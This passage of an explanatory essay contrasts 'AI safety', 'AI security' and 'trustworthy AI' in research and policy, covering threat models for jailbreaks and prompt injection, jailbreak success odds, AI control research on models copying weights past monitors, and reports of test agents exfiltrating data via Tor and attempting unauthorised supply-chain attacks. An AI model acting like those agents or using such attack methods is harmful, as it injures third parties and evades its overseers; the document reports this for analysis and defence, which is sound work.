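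Other sources explain the breadth differently. Amodei and colleagues said they avoided extreme scenarios for the sake of precision. *Studying People to Study AI* says the field took shape in the mid-2010s as organisations were deploying AI systems, which would have made everyday failures more pressing anyway. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, finds a large body of safety work on current systems and describes it as a natural extension of older safety practices. On that view, research on self-driving cars does not dilute AI safety. The documents show that the term became broader and that at least one funder wanted to establish an academic field, but the claim that people broadened the term to gain legitimacy rests mainly on Krueger's testimony.

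### What the word covers in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They define security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. A chatbot that helps a criminal plan an attack is unsafe under the report's definition of safety, even if nobody has broken into it.

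The report includes malicious use partly because it grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments issued a declaration that named misuse among the "particular safety risks" of the most advanced AI, alongside problems of control and cybersecurity. There is also a practical reason to include it, since Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that can write useful software can also help write malware. Habli's distinction between accidents and malicious harm would put these two results of the same ability under different headings.

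The International AI Safety Report defines safety without setting a minimum size of harm. It covers fraud, job losses and loneliness among users of AI companions, as well as loss of control. But the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer addresses bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition did. The report's scope is therefore much wider than catastrophe, but it doesn't include every harm AI can cause.

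The narrower meaning is still common in everyday use. Krueger says people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, but acknowledges that the term also covers more. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), whose subject is responsible AI, uses "AI-Safety community" for researchers concerned with existential threats and "AI-Ethics community" for those concerned mainly with immediate harms. So someone who mentions "the AI safety people" probably means those worried about extinction, even though a government report on AI safety may discuss scams at length. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who rejected the engineering definition, also object to restricting the term to catastrophes.

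### How other researchers hear the label

To sympathetic peers, the label suggests that a group knows a particular literature and takes its arguments seriously. Other researchers are less familiar with that literature. In Field's survey, only 21% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents' beliefs also varied with their knowledge. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

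Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the argument plausible have more reason to read about it. Field gave participants a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation. The sample was also small, and it may be unrepresentative because about 10% of the people Field emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

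Sceptical peers may think a group that uses the label has its priorities wrong. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in mid-2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative risks.

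An earlier survey seems to suggest the opposite. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or something similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported suspicions that the organisation's funding from effective altruists had influenced its questions. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

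The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Views were similarly mixed in Field's results, where 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. None of the three surveys included a question about what "AI safety" means, so they are evidence of what researchers worry about but only indirect evidence of how they understand the label.

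*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed links across more than 6,000 papers and found that most were within the safety and ethics communities, with only fragile links between the two. A group's label may therefore affect who reads its work. *AI Safety for Everyone* warns that tying safety closely to existential risk could exclude researchers who approach it from other angles, and could turn people who doubt predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

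### A centre that leaves the word out

Some groups make the catastrophic-risk argument without using the label "safety". One of the best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In its mission statement, which does not contain the word, CHAI says that future machines will probably be more capable than humans across a wide range of objectives, that humans cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and that some of these solutions may have "negative and perhaps irreversible outcomes". CHAI calls this a problem of control and wants to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems so that such outcomes cannot arise.

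Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of about $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), described it as an academic centre "focused on AI safety". The page *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, calls it an "AI alignment research center". The Alignment Forum's page *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)* gives the centre's aim as preventing "unfriendly AI".

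CHAI's wording sets a demanding standard of evidence, since proving that a system is beneficial would require a precise definition of "beneficial". The centre says this definition depends on the properties of humans, which is why its work includes the social sciences.

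## Security as defence against an adversary

Computer-security researchers usually start with a person who wants the system to fail, whereas people who worry about catastrophe mostly ask what an AI system might do in pursuit of its own goals. Security researchers describe the problem in terms of an asset worth protecting, such as a hospital's records or a model's weights; an adversary who wants to steal, damage or misuse it; and a vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets them do so. Fog can make a car miss a stop sign, but it isn't an adversary, because it doesn't choose where to cause a failure or adapt when the manufacturer improves the camera.

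An adversary can damage three properties of an asset. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see it, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. Copying a language model's weights, or extracting private text from its training data, breaches confidentiality. Flooding the service with requests that need a lot of computing power attacks availability. Slipping harmful examples into the training data, which researchers call poisoning, attacks integrity. In October 2025 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

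Jailbreaks don't fit this scheme well. A customer who talks a chatbot into writing ransomware hasn't read a secret, changed a file or blocked anyone's access. The company could call it a failure of integrity, since the model has stopped following its developer's rules, but the victim may be a school that has never used the chatbot. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. Some people instead treat jailbreaks as part of AI safety, broadly defined.

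### Writing a threat model

A researcher writing a threat model starts by listing the assets and the people who might attack them. It helps to write down what each attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do, and what would count as a successful attack, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a defence has worked.

Suppose a company sells access to a language model that can write and run code, and has trained it to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The company might worry about four kinds of attacker.

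| Attacker | Goal | Access | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer | Get help with a cyberattack | Sends messages and reads the answers | Integrity of the company's rules |
| The author of a web page | Make the model act against the user who asked it to read the page | Plants text but cannot talk to the model directly | Integrity of the user's instructions, confidentiality of the user's files |
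| A spy or a dishonest employee | Copy the weights | Reaches internal servers | Confidentiality of the weights |
| A vandal | Make the service slow or too expensive to run | Sends floods of costly requests | Availability |

Each row needs more detail before anyone can test it. For the customer row, the company might specify an attacker who has read the public documentation but cannot see the weights or the monitoring system. The attacker has ten accounts, a month and enough money for 10,000 messages, and can use another AI model to write them, but cannot bribe staff or break into servers. The attack succeeds if an independent expert judges that at least one answer would be of real help in a cyberattack.

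Changing any of these details can change the result. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so tests of refusal are a poor measure of the risk from that attacker. AISI similarly reported in October 2026 that, for protein models that anyone can download, removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training by a user might undo it.

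The attacker's budget matters too. In AISI's April 2026 tests on simulated networks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A company that tests its defences against an attacker with a tenth of that budget has therefore learned little about how they would hold up against an attacker who can use the full amount.

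### Average loss and worst-case loss

Most machine learning is average-case work. Developers look for the weights that give the smallest average error on ordinary inputs:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x, θ), y) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, *y* is the right answer, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. The model's answer is *f*(*x*, θ), and the loss *L* measures how bad that answer is when the right one is *y*. E is the expected value, here the average over the inputs and answers that occur in ordinary use. "Min over θ" means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

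Security researchers add an attacker, who sees each input and changes it in the most damaging way available:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ, θ), y) ]

δ (delta) is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. "Max over δ in *S*" is the largest loss that any of these changes can cause. For a photograph, *x* + δ is the image after numbers have been added to the brightness of its pixels. For text, it is the message after the attacker's edits.

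The threat model determines which changes *S* contains. For the stickers on the stop sign, *S* might contain every pattern of black and white stickers that fits on the sign. If *S* contains only "no change", the two formulas are the same. If it contains every possible change, no model can do well, because the attacker can swap the photograph of a stop sign for one of a speed-limit sign.

Researchers can rarely calculate the maximum exactly, because *S* is usually far too large to search. Instead, they run the best attacks they have and report the worst loss they find. The true maximum may be higher, so a model that looks robust can look much worse once somebody invents a better attack, even if the model hasn't changed. A mathematical proof can rule this out, but only for the changes that *S* contains.

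### One failure in a million

Take a model that fails on one ordinary input in a million. If 10,000 people each send it one ordinary query, the chance that at least one of them meets a failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. A company that can tolerate one failure in every 100,000 queries would be satisfied. It would still see failures if the service became popular, at a rate of about one a day for a million queries a day.

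An attacker can send unusual queries. Suppose every query has 20 features that can each take one of two forms, such as formal or informal wording. All 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations are equally common in ordinary use, and the model fails on exactly one. An attacker who tries combinations in random order will need about half a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the model's answers show whether the attacker is getting closer. The attacker can send any query, then change one feature at a time, keeping only the changes that help. This will reach the failure in at most 21 attempts. Real models give less clear feedback, so a real attack would probably take longer. Even so, the 1% figure applies only if nobody is looking for the failure.

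The two formulas give very different results for this model. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the average-case loss is about 0.000001. The worst-case loss depends on what the threat model allows. An attacker who may change all 20 features can turn any query into the one that fails, so the loss is 1. An attacker who may change at most five can reach the failure from only 21,700 of the 1,048,576 starting points, so the loss is about 0.02.

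The company could also make the search harder without changing the model, for example by hiding the feedback or closing an account after ten suspicious queries. Security researchers count such measures as defences, which is one reason they often want to test a whole service.

Even when a model refuses most requests in a test made up of attacks, an attacker who keeps trying can still be likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and about 99% in 50.

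Real attempts aren't independent. A request that the model reliably refuses will fail every time, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than these figures. Besides refusals, OpenAI makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers higher risk and gives the systems that monitor those users more context. A security researcher would want to know how often an attacker with a stated budget gets past all of these defences.

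### What security researchers expect

A group that calls its work AI security tells peers that it has a particular attacker in mind, and reviewers at USENIX and similar venues will look for a description of that attacker early in a paper.

Peers also expect adaptive evaluation, in which testers know how the defence works and design their attacks to defeat it. Replaying old attacks is useful but a much weaker test, because a developer can train a model to recognise them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes both kinds of work. People inside and outside the company look for new jailbreaks, and regression tests check that ones found earlier no longer succeed. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A model that refused every jailbreak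 in a collection from the year before could still have been vulnerable to this technique.

A third expectation is about disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Each step is harder with a jailbreak, because there may be no single line of code to repair and the same trick may work on other companies' models, so it isn't obvious whom to tell or when the repair is complete. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far the software industry's disclosure practices could work for AI safeguards. Secrecy also limits what peers can check. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute's work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims, and omits details of its work on dual-use science, which could help people cure diseases or make weapons.

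Where a group publishes is another clue. Most readers at a long-established security conference will have a background in computer security. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning has a more mixed audience, and a paper there on biased lending models might not involve an attacker.

### The other meaning of AI security

Governments often use "AI security" to mean protecting a state and its people from dangerous uses of AI. In this sense the model may be the weapon, whereas in adversarial security it is usually the target. The two senses overlap when a terrorist jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a bomb. But if a criminal poisons the training data of a shop's recommendation system, that is a security problem for the shop and probably not for the state. If a company gives away a powerful model with no safeguards, the state may have a serious problem even though a terrorist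 wouldn't need to jailbreak the model to misuse it.

The British government adopted the national-security sense when it renamed its institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the change in a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute concentrated on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias and discrimination.

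In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." He was explaining why the institute should test models from any country, whether or not their makers release the weights, not claiming that accidents and attacks are equally matters of security. But both documents also repeat a warning from the first International AI Safety Report that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and the statement calls the institute "critical" to dealing with this. So the minister's idea of security could include a danger with no human attacker.

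The American change came in June. According to NIST (2025), the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be industry's main government contact for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure by national-security standards. SSTI, an American science and technology policy organisation, begins its summary of the announcement with measuring and improving the security of AI systems, which is a task in adversarial security.

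The centre was renamed again in October 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its first task is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" (super intelligence) replacing "AI". The centre is also supposed to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the systems of America's adversaries. Other tasks concern economic competition, including ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. A university group offering help with "AI security" could mean any of these, so it would have to say which.

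### Critics and defenders of the new names

Some critics thought the British government was abandoning people harmed by AI in less dramatic ways. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, told Meyer that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" (*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025). He pointed to bias, discrimination and privacy, where the harm is already well established.

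The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raises a different objection. The harms on the British list all have a clear perpetrator, but there may be none when an AI system running a water supply or an electricity grid malfunctions. The article compares focusing on misuse alone to "ignoring the safety of an airplane and only worrying about who the pilot is". It also notes that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, and advises American policymakers not to waste time arguing over names as long as their institute covers both misuse and technical failure.

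Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big AI companies, worried about the quality of the testing. The renamed institute was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory, and AI companies had recently announced that the military and intelligence services would use their models. These models have security weaknesses, and adversaries may extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate these weaknesses. But she warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would clear systems before they were ready, and called for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

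Defenders replied that little had changed. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said that it had focused on security "from the start". In the United States, Chris MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the American institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". He also thought it would be a mistake to divide the problems too rigidly.

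Hogarth's claim is partly right. In May 2024, before "safety" was dropped from its name, AISI reported tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and of agents and safeguards. But its remit was wider. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised research on how to keep people safe as AI progresses unpredictably, which can be necessary even without an attacker. Meyer also notes that the institute had invited grant applications on social problems such as biased systems in transport and the emergency services.

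### What AISI has published since

Meyer thought that the renamed institute no longer appeared to be working on AI that escapes human control. Within a month, AISI was advertising jobs on teams meant to prevent such loss of control, as well as jobs on preventing misuse. The institute also kept using the word "safety", describing itself in its May 2025 research agenda as the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

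The agenda has six risk areas. Three of them, cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science, fit the national-security sense easily. The others are autonomous systems, the ways AI might influence people, and society's ability to cope with AI. AISI works with the Home Office and the police to model how criminals might use AI. For autonomous systems, it borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

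Some of the work on autonomous systems treats the AI as the adversary. AISI has asked, for example, whether a model could copy another model's weights while doing a legitimate task, without a second AI system detecting it. This is an ordinary computer security question, except that the attacker is software that may have picked up a bad goal in training. Researchers call this work AI control, and AISI describes it as overseeing AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". A group doing it could reasonably use either "safety" or "security" as its label.

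AISI has also funded 60 projects on alignment, studied why chatbots flatter their users and published experiments on political persuasion, so critics who expected it to drop everything except crime and weapons were wrong. Birtwistle's objection has proved more accurate, because bias and discrimination are not among the six areas.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, is the report that best fits the institute's new name. It describes tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The institute had written a threat model for the network, called Zero Energy, and had not deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building the network with a security company, SpecterOps,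 and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

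Twelve runs are enough to show that the network is insecure, though they would be too few for a safety engineer to show that failures are rare. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and a network is already insecure if three in four attacks on it succeed.

The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test therefore measured what the models can do. It did not measure whether a criminal could get the public version to do it. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% is more relevant to that question, but the two results are hard to combine, because a jailbreaker who wants one forbidden answer needs only one success, whereas a 15-hour attack gives a monitoring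 system many chances to detect it. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching each of 100 steps, it would miss the whole attack only about 0.6% of the time. An attacker with stolen weights could run the model without any monitor.

Another of AISI's security tests went wrong in a way that supports the aeroplane comparison. On July 28, 2026, AISI staff found that an AI agent was sending data out of a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They had given the agent internet access and turned off its safeguards to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. AISI later reported that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It also investigated why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people rely on. The institute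 classified this as an alignment failure. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later defeated Zero Energy, made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

These cases also show how hard it would be to give Khlaaf the independence she asked for. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards, which required OpenAI's cooperation. The institute describes its work with developers as voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could presumably refuse next time.

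## Trustworthy AI in European and American policy

People who write about trustworthy AI treat safety and security as two items on a longer list. The best-known lists come from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 and from NIST in 2023. Computer scientists had already been using the word "trustworthy" for ordinary software for years.

### Trustworthy computing

Engineers who built computers that keep running when a part breaks called their goal dependability. Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr defined it in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It comprised availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability, and overlapped with security. By this definition, a lift that passengers trust because it looks new is dependable only if there are good grounds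 for trusting it, such as its inspection records.

"Trustworthy" entered American research policy at about the same time. *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a National Research Council report, called a networked system trustworthy if it does what people require of it, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. In January 2002, after several damaging computer worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. NSF later ran a programme called Trustworthy Computing, then replaced it with Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC). It has since changed the programme's full name but kept the abbreviation.

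Jeannette Wing, who had run NSF's computing directorate, applied the older vocabulary to AI in an article called *Trustworthy AI* (2021). She kept properties such as reliability, safety, security and privacy, and added others that matter more for learned systems, including fairness and interpretability. She also explained what changes for people who prove things about software. They traditionally try to show that

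M ⊨ P,

which means that a program *M* has a property *P*. For a trained model, Wing wrote

D, M ⊨ P,

where *D* stands for the data. A claim that a classifier reads 99% of stop signs correctly may be true of photographs from a sunny city and false of photographs from a foggy one, so nobody can prove or refute it without stating which data it refers to.

### The European list

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on April 8, 2019. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group left lawfulness to existing law. For ethics and robustness, it derived four principles from fundamental rights (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned them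 into seven requirements for AI systems.

One of the seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety", covers resilience, security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results and a fallback plan. All of safety engineering and security research would therefore fall under this single requirement.

The group also wrote a list of questions to help organisations check whether they met the requirements. Volunteers tested it between June and December 2019, and the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, appeared in July 2020. Because developers fill it in themselves, a completed list is much better evidence that somebody considered the questions than that the answers are right.

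### The American list

Congress ordered the American framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview describes 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST published the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on January 26, 2023. Organisations can choose whether to use it.

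The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines them, takes several of its definitions from international standards. A safe system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or, if it can't, degrades safely.

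The table matches the two lists by subject.

| Subject | European requirement (2019) | NIST characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Safe |
| Security | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
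| Explanations | Part of "transparency" | Explainable and interpretable |
| Openness and answering for results | Transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate entry; human intervention comes under "safe" |
| Society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry; "safe" covers danger to the environment |

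NIST divides the technical properties more finely, while the European list has separate entries for human control and for effects on society, including on future generations. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for its other characteristics, because a system that doesn't work can't be trustworthy, however private or well documented it is. It treats "accountable and transparent" as related to all the others.

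An AI system that misreads a stop sign in fog has a robustness failure, which NIST places under the heading "valid and reliable". A stop sign altered with stickers to fool the system is an adversarial example, which NIST lists among common security concerns.

NIST can define safety narrowly because the other entries on its list cover what that definition leaves out. Discrimination, which is part of Fearnley and Habli's account of concept creep, is a separate entry, so NIST's definition of "safe" stays close to the engineers' definition. A group that works on trustworthy AI can therefore use "safety" in a narrow sense, even though "trustworthy" is the broadest of the four labels.

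### When the properties conflict

Both lists come with a warning that their items can conflict. NIST gives the example of a system that is easier to interpret but less private. It says that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristics, but also that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting. Analysis can show how large a conflict is, but NIST says that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". People have to decide that in context, and their decision should be transparent and justifiable.

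The European guidelines are more demanding than NIST's framework when requirements conflict. Developers should identify the conflict, assess the risk to fundamental rights, document their reasons and keep reviewing the decision. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the project should not go ahead in that form. NIST's framework also includes a rule for stopping, but it applies to systems whose overall risk is unacceptable.

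A numerical example can illustrate the conflict between privacy and accuracy for small groups. Suppose a hospital is building a model that estimates patients' risk of a disease, starting from how common the disease is in each ethnic group. In the hospital's records, 1,000 of the 10,000 patients in the larger group have the disease (10%), as do 10 of the 50 in the smaller group (20%). To keep the developers from working out any one patient's diagnosis, the hospital adds random noise to both counts of patients with the disease before sharing them. The group sizes are already public.

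A common standard for this is differential privacy. A procedure *M* meets it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in one patient's diagnosis, and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one diagnosis can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the developers learn very little about that patient. One diagnosis changes a count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet the standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 patients at ε = 0.1.

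Fourteen patients shift the rate by only 0.14 percentage points in the larger group, but by 28 points in the smaller group, which is more than the true rate. The noisy count for the smaller group has a ½ × e^(−1), or about 18%, chance of being zero or below. The developers might then conclude that the disease is absent from a group in which it is twice as common.

The hospital has several ways out, and each costs something:

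- It can raise ε to 1. The error in the smaller group falls to about 2.8 points, but one diagnosis can now make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.
- It can collect more records. With 1,000 patients in the smaller group, the error at ε = 0.1 would be about 1.4 points, but those patients may not exist or may not want to take part.
- It can merge the groups. The combined rate is about 10.05%, which is almost exactly right for the larger group and half the true figure for the smaller one.

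The same thing happens with models trained on individual records. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups, including darker-skinned people in a gender-classification task. NIST also notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness.

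Neither document specifies which ε the hospital should choose. Under NIST's approach, the hospital would measure the options, consult the people affected and explain its choice. The European experts would also expect it to ask whether any option is acceptable, and to drop this version of the model if none is. Two hospitals could conscientiously follow the same document and still choose differently, so calling a model "trustworthy" leaves out the most useful information about it.

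### From guidelines to law

One purpose of the EU's AI Act (2024) is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its preamble repeats the experts' seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act turns several of them into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, govern their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct.

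The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The law therefore permits a limited loss of privacy to make systems fairer, under conditions that an inspector can check.

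A separate Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, came out in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all of these companies, while the third chapter, "Safety and Security", is only for makers of the most capable models.

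The chapter covers four of the labels' meanings described earlier. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security, and loss of control is the central worry of catastrophic-risk safety. Signatories also promise to protect their models' weights from theft, which is adversarial security, and to carry out risk assessments much like those of safety engineers. Discrimination is not among the four risks, although companies must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

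Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and had to show in other ways that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A company can therefore accept the safety and security parts of Europe's programme for trustworthy AI without signing up to the rest.

### The NIST framework in 2026

The 2023 version of the American framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The list's entry on fairness mentions equity and discrimination, and the framework's summary connects responsible AI with sustainability, but it is hard to tell whether NIST will delete a few words or rewrite whole passages.

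The word "trustworthy" seems safer. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said it aims, among other things, to "transform the way that AI system trustworthiness is measured" and to help the United States dominate technical standards. According to its page for the framework, NIST released a concept note on April 7 for guidance on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". The guidance would help operators of essential services choose practices for managing AI risks.

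In American policy, the term "AI" may be more likely to disappear than "trustworthy". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "super intelligence". NIST's general AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the framework listed on it is still called the AI Risk Management Framework. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies have also been inconsistent.

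### Can a machine be trusted?

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people who trust someone can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. A driver whose brakes fail may feel betrayed by the mechanic who promised to fix them, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the brakes. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this distinction to AI and concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and can't be held responsible for what it does.

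The best-known version of this objection came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the European expert group. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that he was not proud of the guidelines but thought them the best in the world on the subject. In extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that good, robust AI would make an unethical company or government better at behaving unethically.

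One reply to the charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense is that "trustworthy" is a technical term in this field. People already call a ladder trustworthy without expecting it to care about them, and service that can "justifiably be trusted", in Avižienis and colleagues' phrase, requires only good grounds for trust. This answers the charge fairly well, but it does less to address the danger that members of the public who haven't read the definitions will mistake a statement about error rates for a promise of good intentions.

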